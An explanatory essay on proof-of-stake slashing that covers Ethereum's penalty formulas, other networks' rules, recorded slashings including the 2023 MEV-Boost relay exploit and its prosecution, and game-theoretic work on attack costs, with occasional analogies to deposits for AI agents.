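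The charge for missed votes depends on a base reward, which was 413 gwei per ETH when 24 million ETH was staked. A gwei is a billionth of an ETH. Validators who miss a vote pay for its source and target parts, which have a combined weight of 40 out of 64, but not for its head. Over the whole hold, a 32 ETH validator loses

8,192 × 413 × 32 × 40/64 gwei ≈ 0.068 ETH.

The base reward falls as the total stake grows, so this charge does too. The following table gives the losses of a validator with 32 ETH when the total stake is 24 million ETH.

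| Stake slashed in the window | Initial penalty | Correlation penalty | Missed votes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.0078 ETH | 0.0001 ETH | 0.068 ETH | 0.076 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.0078 ETH | 0.96 ETH | 0.068 ETH | 1.04 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 0.0078 ETH | 9.6 ETH | 0.068 ETH | 9.68 ETH |
| One third of all stake | 0.0078 ETH | everything left | part of the charge | 32 ETH |

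A lone offender loses about 0.24% of its stake, and nearly 90% of that loss is for missed votes. The penalty is mild for someone who double-signed because they left a spare machine running, but a weak deterrent to anyone who can earn more than 0.076 ETH by double-signing once. At least one validator has double-signed for profit.

Operators can't know the penalty in advance because it depends on what other validators do in the following 18 days. A company that runs thousands of validators on the same software faces the greatest risk, since one fault could make all of them double-sign at once. Spreading validators across independent systems reduces the likely penalty, and Helius counts this incentive to diversify among the main advantages of correlated penalties.

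Ethereum phased in the full correlation penalty. The multiplier was one at launch, and two later upgrades raised it to two and then three. With a multiplier of one, validators holding a third of the total stake would have lost only about a third of their own stake for a coordinated attack. The early leniency gave operators time to learn how to run the system.

Until Electra, the software also rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH. In the 1% case, a 32 ETH validator would have paid no correlation penalty, because 0.96 ETH rounds down to zero. Ethereum now calculates the penalty in gwei, so even an isolated offence incurs a small correlation penalty.

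The charge for missed votes is more controversial. Buterin defends it as a way to stop validators from slashing themselves to escape an inactivity leak. The leak is a separate penalty that drains stake, slowly at first, from absent validators when the chain has gone more than four epochs without finalizing a block. By mike and barnabé's calculation, a 32 ETH validator loses 0.00026 ETH in a 16-epoch leak and 1 ETH in a 1,024-epoch leak, which lasts about four and a half days. Edgington replies in eth2book that validators could leave by an ordinary exit instead, and compares the charge to "kicking a man when he's down".

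The Electra formulas still apply in December 2026. Ethereum's *Fulu*, the specification for the upgrade after Electra, scheduled for December 3, 2025, lists no change to them. Ethereum's *Gloas*, the draft specification for the upgrade after Fulu, would stop the software from choosing slashed validators to propose blocks. The software can currently choose them until they exit, but the network rejects any blocks they propose.

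Gloas would also let validators leave faster by replacing the limit of 256 ETH in exits per epoch with a rate tied to total stake. A third of the stake could then leave in about 49 days, so there would be less time to catch a large group. Developers have scheduled the upgrade that includes Gloas for a test network on December 15, but they have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

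### Why the initial penalty fell

Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain launched with an initial penalty of 1/128 of the validator's balance. Two upgrades raised it to 1/64 and then 1/32. Electra later cut it to 1/4096, which reduced the penalty for a 32 ETH validator from 1 ETH to 0.0078 ETH.

The cut was meant to encourage fewer, larger validators. A validator's effective balance previously could not exceed 32 ETH, so a company staking 2,048 ETH had to run 64 validators, often on the same machine. Each sent its own votes, which added to the network's traffic. Electra raised the limit to 2,048 ETH so that operators could merge their validators.

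The network wanted operators to merge their validators, but the old initial penalty, 1/32 of a validator's stake, made merging risky. If a fault made one of the company's 64 validators double-sign, the company lost 1 ETH. After a merger, the same fault would have cost it 64 ETH, because the penalty would have applied to all 2,048 ETH. The new rate of 1/4096 reduces that initial penalty to 0.5 ETH.

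In 2023, mike and barnabé suggested other ways to reduce this risk, such as a fixed initial penalty of 1 ETH or one that grew more slowly than the balance. One version raised the balance to the power of 3/4 before dividing by 32, which would have charged a 2,048 ETH validator about 9.5 ETH. Another option was to abolish the initial penalty, which the text of Ethereum's proposal to raise the limit still lists as under discussion. Edgington had also argued for abolition, because in practice the penalty had mainly hurt small stakers who ran one key in two places.

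The forum post also proposed a gentler correlation penalty, 9 × B × S²/T². It would still take a validator's entire balance when a third of all stake is slashed, but when 1% is slashed, it would take 0.029 ETH from a 32 ETH validator instead of 0.96 ETH. Electra kept the linear formula, so the reduction applies mainly to isolated offences.

Ethereum's designers could make this reduction without weakening the penalty for finalizing two conflicting histories, because the correlation penalty still takes everything from a group with a third of the stake. The reduction does weaken protection against a lone validator that seeks a small gain by signing two conflicting blocks or votes. A similar reduction would suit an AI agent's deposit badly, because a laboratory that loses its hour of computing suffers the same harm whether or not other agents sold something twice that month.

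### A fixed fraction and a permanent ban

Cosmos networks take the same fraction of an offender's stake regardless of how many others offend. The Cosmos Hub takes 5%, so a validator with a stake worth 32 ETH would lose the equivalent of 1.6 ETH, about 21 times Ethereum's penalty for an isolated offence. Ethereum's total penalty exceeds 5% once the network slashes validators holding about 1.6% of all stake in the same window. If validators with a third of the stake attack together, they lose their entire stake under Ethereum's formula, compared with 5% under the Hub's.

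The Hub therefore punishes careless operators more severely than Ethereum does, but punishes coordinated attackers far less severely. Its fixed penalty lets validators know what they would lose before they sign, and the software can collect it immediately, without waiting to see how many others offend.

Cosmos also "tombstones" the validator, permanently barring its identity from the validator set. But validators on most networks don't reveal who operates them, and Alston and colleagues point out that an operator can create a new identity with its remaining stake and apply again. Investigators can sometimes trace coins from the old identity to the new one, but this takes skill and effort, and a protocol could not do it reliably on its own. A tombstoned operator still loses its established name, which may matter more to a company that depends on attracting other people's coins. An AI agent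 could similarly evade a ban by generating a new key, unless someone had tied the old key to a principal.

Much of the penalty falls on people who took no part in the double-signing. In Cosmos, coin holders can delegate their coins to a validator, which votes with them and shares the rewards. Suppose a validator votes with 100,000 coins, 2,000 of its own and 98,000 from delegators. If it double-signs, the network takes 5,000 coins, 100 from the validator and 4,900 from the delegators. Delegators share the loss because their coins gave the validator its voting power, and the threat gives them a reason to choose careful validators. But few of them can inspect how a validator stores its keys, and the validator that made the mistake bears only 2% of the loss.

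### What other networks charge

Alston and colleagues collected the rules of the staked networks among the 100 largest by market value and of some smaller ones. Of the 75 networks that take a percentage of stake for double-signing, 63 take between 4% and 6%. Six take 2% or less, and four take more than 8%. Penalties for being offline are much lower, at no more than 0.25% on 65 of the 79 networks that have them.

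The cluster around 5% is weak evidence that networks agree on the right penalty. Many of them started from the same Cosmos software, and the researchers drew on a website that lists the settings of every Cosmos-based chain. They consider copying a likely explanation, because networks that share code tend to have similar penalties. Dozens of development teams may have kept the setting that came with the software.

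The penalties also vary widely in dollars, which the percentages don't show. The researchers calculated each network's penalty for a validator with the minimum stake. A fifth of the networks charged about a dollar or less for double-signing, and the highest penalty was $375,600. Nobody can yet tell from this variation whether larger penalties prevent more offences, because public records of slashing are too incomplete and most networks have no site that lists the events.

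Double-signing carries no penalty on several large networks, including Avalanche, Tron, Cardano, Polygon, Hedera, Aptos, Near and Algorand. The lack of a penalty is consistent with Algorand's protocol, which can't identify the attackers after a split. Cardano's developers argue that their design gives validators good incentives by other means. The Casper network, which is separate from Ethereum's Casper protocol, had switched off its penalty, and Radix planned to introduce one.

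Other networks keep a role for human judgment. On Flow, the penalty for double-signing is decided case by case. On the Q network, participants called root nodes propose a slashing and choose the amount, although the network's constitution defines the offences in advance. These arrangements can spare an operator whose backup machine failed, but they don't make commitments self-enforcing, because someone has to decide to impose the loss.

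The figures can also go out of date quickly. The survey, dated August 2025, still lists Ethereum's initial penalty as 1 ETH, although Electra had already reduced it.

### Solana records the offence first

Solana has never slashed a validator. Its fallback is what Helius calls social slashing, in which honest participants agree outside the network to restart it without the offender's stake. They can judge each case, but the process takes so much coordination that they could only use it against a serious attack.

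Solana's developers have proposed a program, SIMD-0204, that checks and records evidence of an offence without taking any stake. It covers only one offence, signing two versions of a block for the same slot. The reporter submits two conflicting fragments with the validator's signature, and the program checks that they belong to the same slot and stores the result. It accepts one report for each validator and slot, and only within 432,000 slots (about two days) of the offence. Helius says a prototype is running on Solana's test network and that activation on the main network is the next step.

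A companion change, SIMD-0180, links the right to produce blocks directly to the account that holds a validator's stake. Without that link, the program could prove that a key signed two blocks but might be unable to identify whose stake to take.

A public record could have some effect before any penalties exist, because delegators can see it and move their coins elsewhere. It also lets developers find mistakes in the evidence rules before those mistakes cost anyone money. Operators of AI agents could likewise publish proven contradictions before putting deposits at risk.

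The penalties belong to another proposal, SIMD-0212, which Helius describes as still under discussion. The suggested formula takes nothing from validators until the stake involved in violations passes a threshold of about 1% of the total. Beyond that, the fraction taken is

(3 × (V − L)/T)²,

where V is the stake in violation, L is the threshold, and T is the total stake. With 10% of the stake in violation, each offender would lose 7.3%, compared with 30% under Ethereum's correlation penalty. If more than a third were in violation, the proposal calls for taking all of the offenders' stake.

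Duplicate blocks are more serious than voting offences, so the formula would multiply the stake behind them by ten. A validator with 0.5% of the stake that signed two blocks would count as 5% and lose about 1.4%, even if nobody else offended. The proposal would let small voting errors go unpunished while penalizing a medium-sized validator for a duplicate block.

Who should pay is also an open question. Most validators on Solana, apart from private ones, vote almost entirely with delegated coins, so slashing would mainly hurt their delegators. Helius describes an alternative that would destroy only the operator's own stake and return the delegated coins to their owners, who would miss some rewards while they chose another validator. Operators would then need a minimum stake of their own, because one who voted only with other people's coins would lose nothing.

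## Who has been slashed, and for what

Ethereum has been slashing validators since its proof-of-stake chain started in December 2020, while Solana's developers are still debating penalties. By June 2026, Ethereum had slashed 573 validators on 151 different days, according to the *Slashings* page of Rated, a service that tracks validators. Nearly all the cases with a known cause were accidents in which an operator ran one signing key in two places. One attacker double-signed on purpose and took at least $20 million.

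### 573 validators out of two million

People had registered more than 2.04 million Ethereum validators by August 2025, judging by the numbering in MigaLabs' *Ethereum Validators*. Ethereum has therefore slashed fewer than one in 3,500 of them. Published totals of slashed validators differ slightly, partly because of counting errors. MigaLabs once found that a popular website listed two validators as slashed twice, although a validator can be slashed only once.

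Most offences involve votes, which validators cast far more often than they propose blocks. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to May 15, 2023, of which 230 were for votes and 18 for block proposals. In 81% of cases, the evidence reached a block within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence, though this figure excludes offences that no one reported.

As far as Benjamin Edgington could determine for eth2book, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps hoping to stay online if one failed. Running a spare machine this way isn't worth the risk, because an offline validator loses only about 0.0019 ETH a day for missed votes at the rates used in the previous section. One isolated slashing therefore costs as much as being offline for 40 days. Before the Electra upgrade of May 2025 cut the initial penalty,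 it cost as much as 570 days offline.

Three companies account for 45% of the total. Rated attributes 108 slashings to the exchange Kraken, 99 to Bitcoin Suisse and 50 to Ankr, which runs validators for customers. The table below groups Rated's figures by how many keys an operator runs.

| Operator | All time | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 keys | 243 | 0 | 1 |
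| 1,000 to 5,000 keys | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 100 to 1,000 keys | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 to 100 keys | 23 | 0 | 9 |
| Solo stakers | 227 | 36 | 26 |
| Total | 573 | 50 | 92 |

The largest operators have had only one validator slashed in two years, which suggests that they have learned to manage their keys. Solo stakers are still slashed for key-management mistakes a few times a month. Rated's data shows no large incident in the first half of 2026. In the biggest case it lists for that period, an operator with about 4,600 validators had six slashed around March.

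Large operators also submit much of the evidence. Rated credits Coinbase with reporting 57 slashings, Kraken with 38 and Binance with 31. This is to be expected, since the reward goes to whoever proposes the block, although some of these companies may only have included evidence that others found.

### Ankr runs 39 keys in two places

The largest recent incident happened on September 10, 2025, among validators using SSV Network. SSV splits a validator's private key among several operators so that none of them can sign alone. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes two separate events. Ethereum slashed one validator at 11:51 UTC, and about an hour and a half later it began slashing 39 validators that belonged to Ankr.

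SSV Labs contacted Ankr at 13:38, and seven minutes later Ankr shut down the operators involved. That afternoon Ankr confirmed the cause. During routine maintenance, its staff had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV, and both copies were voting.

SSV's own logs showed no double-signing. For the single validator, they contained one signature for the epoch in question, while the public chain had two. If Ankr's two installations kept separate records of past votes, each could have signed votes that were consistent with its own record but conflicted with the other's. Similarly, two copies of an AI agent with separate calendars could both sell the same cluster hour.

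The two events explain why some reports give 39 slashed validators and others 40. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Rare Mass Slashing Event Linked to Operator Issues* (2025) reported 39. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* also included the single validator, which had moved to SSV from Allnodes, another provider, two months earlier. According to CoinDesk, investigators suspected that a second setup was still running for that validator too.

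The reported losses are hard to reconcile with Ethereum's penalty rule. CoinDesk wrote that one validator with a stake of 2,020 ETH had lost about 0.3 ETH, or $1,300. CryptoSlate applied that loss to all 40 validators to get a possible total of $52,000. But Ethereum's initial penalty is 1/4096 of the stake, so a validator with 2,020 ETH would lose 0.49 ETH and one with 32 ETH would lose 0.0078 ETH. The initial penalties for 39 validators with 32 ETH each add up to about 0.3 ETH, so the reports may have attributed the group's penalty to one validator.

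If Ankr's validators were that size, each lost less than 0.1 ETH, including the charges for missed votes, and the group lost roughly 3 ETH, or $13,000. CryptoSlate reports that nearly 100 Bitcoin Suisse validators lost almost $200,000, or about $2,000 each, in November 2023, when the initial penalty was still 1 ETH.

### A double-signature worth $20 million

The one deliberate case in Edgington's account took place in April 2023 and exploited MEV-Boost, software through which a validator sells the right to fill its block. Builders assemble blocks and bid for that right, and an intermediary called a relay passes their offers to the validator. The validator first sees only a block's header, a short summary of the contents. The relay reveals the transactions once the validator signs the header, which commits it to that block, because a validator that could read the transactions before signing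 could steal the profitable ones.

Many of those transactions come from sandwich bots. When a sandwich bot sees a customer's order to buy a coin, it buys the same coin just before, which pushes the price up, and sells just after. Flashbots' *Post mortem*, by the organization that maintains MEV-Boost, reconstructs how the attacker turned this habit against the bots:

1. The attacker registered a validator on March 16, 2023.
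2. Shortly before its turn to propose a block, the attacker posted orders to trade coins at any price, as bait. Several bots prepared sandwiches around them, and a builder put these into a block.
3. The attacker signed a header for that block with two of its fields set to zero, which made it invalid.
4. The relay checked the signature but not the fields. It tried to publish the block, and the network rejected it, but the relay sent the attacker the contents anyway.
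5. The attacker used the bots' purchases in a new block, took the other side of their trades, and published the new block in the same slot.

The indictment lists eight bait transactions (Blockworks, *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, 2024). In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 (Chowdhary, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, 2026).

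The zeros also helped the attacker win the slot. Normally the relay would publish the original block first, and a rival block would have to overtake it. The network had rejected the original, so the attacker's block had no competition.

The attacker had signed two different headers for one slot, so Ethereum slashed the validator. It lost 1 ETH in the initial penalty and about 0.08 ETH for missed votes, roughly $2,000 in total at the time. Flashbots estimated the theft at about $20 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* puts it at about $25 million, which matches the indictment's figure for what the bots spent on the eight trades.

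Even on the lower estimate, the attacker gained about 10,000 times the penalty. Slashing the validator's entire 32 ETH would have cost the attacker less than $60,000, so no penalty limited to the stake could have deterred this attack. Ethereum detected the offense and collected the penalty, but the size of the penalty did not depend on how much a validator could gain from a faulty relay. The cluster agent's deposit could likewise fail to deter a double sale worth far more than usual.

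In response, relays now withhold a block's contents until they have successfully published the block. While fixing the fault, Flashbots and the relay's operators found a related attack. A validator with two turns in a row could request the first block too late to publish it, miss that slot, and exploit its transactions in the next slot. It would sign only one block per slot, so the rule against double-signing would not apply. An honest validator with a slow connection would look the same to the relay. Relays therefore stopped accepting requests two seconds into the slot, then extended the deadline to three seconds because honest validators had started missing their turns.

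Later that month the attacker wrote to Flashbots, asked to be called "low carb crusader", and disclosed another weakness. Miller's *Disclosure* explains that a validator could request a block before its slot began, read the contents, and spread a rival block while much of the network was still holding back the original. The validator would be slashed but would gain the bots' money. Flashbots changed its relay the same day and found from its logs that nobody had used the method there.

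### The prosecution of the Peraire-Bueno brothers

In May 2024, US prosecutors charged brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The Department of Justice said nobody had previously faced charges for such a scheme. The jury failed to agree on a verdict in November 2025, and the judge declared a mistrial.

The prosecution and defence disagreed about whether the brothers had deceived anyone. DL News reports that prosecutors cited the invalid signature and the way the brothers switched a bait transaction from a purchase to a sale. The defence replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades in the block. Prosecutors also argued that the brothers had falsely presented themselves as an honest validator. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief against that theory.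 According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), the group's director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, feared that the theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators.

On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person receiving it, and Clarke found that the zeros in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked those fields. Clarke also described Ethereum as an adversarial environment "with no terms of use". Chowdhary reports that the judge closed the case, so there will be no retrial.

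Clarke ruled only on whether the evidence supported these charges, not on whether the conduct was right or broke other laws. But the ruling leaves the loss of about 1 ETH as the only penalty anyone has imposed for the attack, apart from the burden of the prosecution. A company selling computing time would normally have a contract with its customers, so a court could treat a double sale differently.

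### Neutron's validators face a vote

Cosmos has no single record comparable to Ethereum's, but the validator company kjnodes lists penalties on two smaller networks of the same type. It lists 35 penalties for being offline on one network up to July 2024, and six on the other up to March 2026. It lists none for double-signing on either network.

In August 2023, the Cosmos Hub's validators were also running Neutron, a new blockchain secured by their stake on the Hub. During a software upgrade, two of them each signed two messages for the same Neutron block, apparently by accident. On the Hub, the software would have slashed and permanently barred them. But the developers had worried that a fault in a new chain could cause innocent validators to be punished, so the Hub's coin holders voted on whether to slash them.

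Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’ double-signing* describes the arguments before voting closed on August 23. Some validators doubted that running Neutron was worth the risk if an honest mistake could cost them part of their stake. David Rodriguez, an analyst at Blockworks, wanted the community to apply the Hub's usual penalty, then perhaps reimburse the validators and vote to readmit them. A colleague, Ren Yu Kong, suggested moving the slashed coins to a community account, from which a committee could return them.

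Both proposals would keep the penalty automatic and leave any leniency to human judgment. Under the vote that took place, a validator would be punished only if enough coin holders voted for it, so the penalty was no more automatic than on Flow or Q.

Voting was also slow. Cosmos' *ADR 005* (2023), the design document for a replacement, notes that a vote took two weeks and that validators could withdraw their stake after three. So someone had to find the double-signing and submit a proposal within a week, or the stake could be gone before the vote ended.

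Under the new design, anyone can send the Hub the two conflicting votes with a block header from the chain where the offence happened. The header supplies the validator's public key and the chain's identifier, and the Hub checks the signatures itself. The first version of this design let the Hub suspend an offender but not slash its stake, because the Hub bases a penalty on the stake a validator had when it offended, and the evidence gives only a block height on the other chain. To convert that height into a moment in its own history, the Hub would have to rely on records that a corrupt chain could falsify.

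For the same reason, the Hub couldn't tell how old the evidence was, so it might suspend a validator for a very old offence. The developers made the suspension indefinite rather than permanent because a malicious validator could have used a permanent ban to avoid a later slashing. A similar difficulty would arise if an agent made promises on one system and kept its deposit on another, unless the penalty were a fixed sum regardless of when the agent signed.

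### Deterred, or never tempted

Ethereum's slashing record contains hundreds of accidents and one known attack. The threat of slashing may have deterred other attackers, but most validators have never had much to gain from double-signing, since creating a second final history requires a third of all staked ETH. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) reports the total at the end of September 2026, a third of which is 14.6 million ETH, or about $26 billion at mid-November prices. The largest incident in Rated's data involved 77 validators with at most 2,464 ETH between them, and nobody has come close to testing the penalty that takes a large group's entire stake.

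Electra's cut to the initial penalty allows a rough test of deterrence, because it took effect near the boundary between the last two columns of the table. If the larger penalty had been deterring many offences, slashings should have risen sharply after the cut. They rose from 50 to 92, but only to 53 if the 39 caused by Ankr's mistake are excluded. The numbers are small, and operators were merging validators in the same period, which reduced the number of keys that could be slashed. Still, the figures fit the view that most slashings are accidents and that the size of the penalty has little effect on how often they happen.

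Ethereum's slashing rules were meant to discourage risky setups as well as punish attackers. Edgington notes that Buterin included slashing for block proposals specifically to discourage people from running a main machine and a backup at the same time. The penalty does fall on operators who do this, and the largest operators now rarely make the mistake. But they also risk losing customers to competitors after an embarrassing failure, and the figures don't show how much of their care comes from the fear of losing stake.

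## When the validators being punished control the ledger

The argument that Ethereum's largest penalty would deter a group with a third of the stake still rests on theory. Validators decide which blocks become final, so a group large enough to split the ledger might keep reports of its offence off the ledger, or sell its stake before anyone files a report.

### Expensive for the attacker alone

Budish and colleagues consider an attack cheap if the attackers can recover everything they invested. Suppose attackers hold $40 million of the $100 million staked on a network, and they split its history into two conflicting versions. If the currency then loses half its value and the software slashes no one, the attackers lose $20 million, but honest validators lose $30 million. The researchers call such an attack "expensive due to collapse".

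They look instead for protocols that are "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC. Such a protocol meets two conditions when prices stay fixed:

- honest participants can always recover the full value of their investment;
- after any split in the ledger, the attackers can't recover the full value of theirs.

The definition doesn't account for what attackers gain, for example by spending the same coins twice. It guarantees that they lose something, but not that they lose more than they gain.

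Whether a protocol can be EAAC depends on whether honest participants are always active and whether messages always arrive within a known time.

| Honest participants | Message delays | Attackers' share | Can a protocol be EAAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes inactive | Known limit | One half or more | No |
| Always active | No known limit | One third or more | No |
| Always active | Known limit | Less than two thirds | Yes |

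Bitcoin has to keep running when many of its participants are offline. If two groups each hold half the resources on such a network, either must be able to continue without the other. If one group is made up of attackers, it can build a history in private and publish it later. The attackers have signed only one history, and a newcomer can't tell which group stayed silent on purpose. Any rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed. This is one reason for Ethereum's inactivity leak, which takes stake from absent validators, since slashing can work only if honest validators stay active.

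### Selling before the victims compare notes

The impossibility result for unlimited delays also has a short proof. Suppose honest validators in Tokyo, honest validators in London, and attackers each hold a third of the stake. A network failure stops all messages between Tokyo and London, but the attackers can reach both.

The attackers run two copies of the validator software. They behave toward Tokyo like honest validators who have heard nothing from London. Tokyo has to keep confirming transactions, because the protocol must keep working when a third of the stake goes silent. The attackers do the same with London, and the two cities confirm different histories.

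Both histories include the attackers' requests to withdraw their stake. Once the withdrawal delay has passed, the attackers sell their coins. When messages get through, Tokyo and London can prove that the attackers signed both histories, but there is no stake left to take. A crash in the currency wouldn't hurt the attackers either, because they no longer own any coins.

If message delays have no known limit, they can outlast any fixed withdrawal delay. Even with a known limit, the same attack works if attackers can confirm their withdrawals and cash out before it passes. The withdrawal delay therefore has to be longer than the time honest people might need to reach each other by any means, including outside the network. Budish and colleagues suggest this could take days or weeks.

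Ethereum's exit queue gives considerable protection here because during a one-week failure it would release about 400,000 ETH, less than 3% of what attackers with a third of the stake would hold.

### Removing the culprits without their votes

Budish and colleagues modify Tendermint to construct an EAAC protocol for networks with a known limit on message delays. They add a third stage of voting because the usual two don't guarantee that proof of guilt reaches every honest validator promptly. With the third stage and a long enough withdrawal delay, the proof arrives while the culprits' stake is still locked.

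Honest validators then stop running the ordinary protocol, in which the culprits could refuse to vote for their own punishment. They switch to a recovery procedure that chooses a new starting block without the culprits' stake. The procedure is based on the Dolev-Strong protocol, which lets honest participants agree on a leader's proposal no matter how many others are dishonest, as long as message delays are limited.

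The two-thirds limit exists because honest validators must be a majority after the culprits are removed. If 60 of 100 equal validators are attackers, the proof identifies at least 34 of them. Removing those leaves 40 honest validators and at most 26 attackers, so the honest majority can approve the new starting block. With 67 attackers, 33 might remain alongside 33 honest validators, and neither side would have a majority.

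Attackers can also limit their losses by double-signing with only a third of the total stake and behaving properly with the rest. If they hold half of all stake, they can keep a third of what they own. No protocol can guarantee a larger loss without punishing validators who have done nothing provably wrong.

Designers can protect a network against larger groups of attackers if they accept that it will stall more easily. If the network needs to keep running only when less than 20% of the stake is faulty, it can be EAAC against attackers who hold just under 80%.

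Later work extends the result to other protocols. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) adds a confirmation vote and has validators pass on the signatures they receive, so that the next group of validators sees any conflict in time to slash the culprits. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) examines repeated attacks. After one recovery, attackers who began with less than five ninths of the voting power can't split or stall the ledger again, because the recovery takes a third of the total voting power from them and leaves them with less than a third of the remainder. After two recoveries, that threshold rises to two thirds.

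### Asking for accomplices without signing anything slashable

A validator that wants to split the ledger needs accomplices. Without slashing, it could sign two conflicting blocks, see who followed, and lose nothing if nobody did. Slashing is supposed to stop this because the conflicting signatures are evidence against the validator, and it would have to produce them before learning whether others would join.

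Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a way to search without taking that risk:

1. Validators sign up through a smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger. They sign a statement that they are willing to attack, which isn't a vote for a block and commits them to nothing.
2. At a deadline, the contract adds up their voting power. If the total is too small, it calls off the attack and everyone continues as before.
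3. If the total is large enough, the members sign and finalize two conflicting blocks. They leave every report against them out of the ledger and include their own withdrawal requests.
4. They keep control until all their stake is free.

The attack begins only when the group reaches the "monopoly threshold", the smallest share that lets it finalize any two conflicting blocks by itself and choose which transactions enter the ledger. Chung and Liu-Zhang don't give a number for this threshold. In a protocol that needs two thirds of the votes for finality, the group would need about two thirds, because it can't count on honest votes. Their attack starts roughly where Budish and colleagues' guarantee ends, so the two results don't conflict.

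Let ε be each member's gain from a successful attack, for example from spending coins twice. A validator willing to attack receives

- 0 if the willing validators together fall short of the threshold;
- ε if they reach it.

Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that this plan is an ex post Nash equilibrium, so no willing validator can do better by changing only its own behaviour, whichever of the others turn out to be honest. This holds for any ε above zero. A validator with $1 million at stake would join for a gain of $1, because in the model it has no chance of being slashed.

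Rewards for informers may not break up the group. Each member can post an extra deposit that the contract burns if any member is slashed. If the deposit is at least as large as the rewards for reporting all the others, no member profits by informing. A network could also make joining the contract an offence, but members could then join through anonymous accounts. Punishing a validator for the actions of an account not linked to it would risk punishing an honest validator.

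The proof shows that the attack is one stable outcome, but honest behaviour is also stable, because a validator that signs up alone gains nothing. The model assumes that honest validators never sign up, which excludes an obvious trap. Suppose the threshold is 67 of 100 validators, 64 are willing to attack, and three defenders pretend to be willing. The contract starts the attack, but the defenders refuse to double-sign. The other 64 double-sign and so publish evidence against themselves, without enough votes to finalize both blocks. If the contract required deposits, the defenders would lose some money but could still set the trap.

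Attackers would find it harder to leave Ethereum than the network in the model, where they all withdraw together. Two thirds of the 43.8 million ETH staked would take about 500 days to pass through the current exit queue, or about 100 days under the draft Gloas rules. Validators also lose their votes as they leave, so a group that started just above the threshold would soon fall below it while most of its stake was still locked.

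The attack is therefore far from practical, and Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealized. It still shows that the amount staked does not by itself measure a network's security, because increasing everyone's stake tenfold would not deter a group that could block its own punishment.

### What a bribe would cost

An attacker can also pay validators to double-sign. In a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb argue that slashing raises the cost of these bribes from almost nothing to a third of all stake. They consider a validator that has staked S and expects a reward R for honest work. A briber offers B₁ if the attack fails and B₂ if it succeeds. The table shows what the validator ends up with.

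| Validator's choice | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, no slashing | S + R | 0 |
| Accept, no slashing | S + B₁ | B₂ |
| Refuse, with slashing | S + R | S |
| Accept, with slashing | B₁ | B₂ |

For the case without slashing, Kannan and Deb assume that a successful attack makes the currency worthless. Contrary to what many people expect, this threat doesn't keep validators honest, because it harms those who refuse the bribe as much as those who accept. The briber can offer slightly more than R if the attack fails and slightly more than zero if it succeeds. Accepting is then better in both cases, so everyone accepts, the attack succeeds, and the briber pays almost nothing.

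With slashing, the bribe has to replace the S that a validator loses by accepting, since it would keep S by refusing even if the attack succeeded. The briber needs validators with a third of the stake, and bribing them on Ethereum would have cost about $26 billion at mid-November 2026 prices.

This calculation assumes that the currency keeps its value after a successful attack on a network with slashing. *The case against slashing?*, a 2024 reply on the blog cryptologie.net, argues that people would lose trust in the currency anyway. Including that loss in the table lowers the bribe needed, because refusing no longer fully protects a validator's money. If the coins keep 40% of their value, a validator that refuses ends up with 0.4S, and a bribe slightly above that is enough. If the coins become worthless, a tiny payment for a successful attack is enough again, although the briber must also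 credibly promise to pay more than S + R if the attack fails.

The reply also questions how much the penalty for a failed attack matters, since a group strong enough to attack would usually succeed. It raises the possibility that a third of the network could censor the report or halt the network. Kannan and Deb leave this out of their table by assuming that the penalty reaches a ledger the attackers don't control.

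That assumption is more realistic when a separate network holds the stake. EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, lets people use staked ETH to back other services as well. An attack on one of those services would probably not move the price of ETH, so fear of a crash would not deter attackers. But Ethereum can slash the culprits even if they run the whole service, because Ethereum's validators process the penalty.

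### How much the stake has to cover

Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets in June 2023, secured by $33 billion of stake. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) explain in *STAKESURE* why this gap is less dangerous than it looks. Attackers can't award themselves other people's coins, because everyone who runs the full software would reject any block that did this. But they can profit by reversing a payment after the recipient has given something up outside the ledger, as when an exchange pays out dollars for ETH.

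The attackers also have to publish their rival history quickly, before people can agree on which history appeared first and ignore the other. A third of the stake therefore only has to be worth more than the vulnerable payments made before then. If that third is worth $10 billion and exchanges pay out $1 billion an hour, the network is safe if agreement takes five hours but not if it takes twelve. Exchanges can reduce the risk by waiting before they pay.

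Under STAKESURE, those that don't want to wait could bid for insurance in advance. If validators double-signed, the network would use part of the slashed stake to compensate the insured and burn the rest. Total cover could not exceed a third of the stake, so the insured payments could not exceed the money backing them. Because part of the slashed stake is burned, attackers would lose something even if they bought all the cover themselves.

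Paying victims would suit the cluster agent's customers, since burning its deposit does nothing for the laboratory that lost its hour. But insurance funded by slashing pays out only if the penalty takes effect. If a group of validators could censor the reports and withdraw their deposits, the insured would get nothing.

### Forks and courts

When the attackers control the ledger, people can still punish them through social slashing, Solana's fallback, by moving to a new version of the ledger that leaves out the attackers' stake. The attackers keep their votes on the old version, but those votes matter little if exchanges and users have moved to the new one. Chung and Liu-Zhang exclude this response from their model and say it may be the only effective one against the attack they describe.

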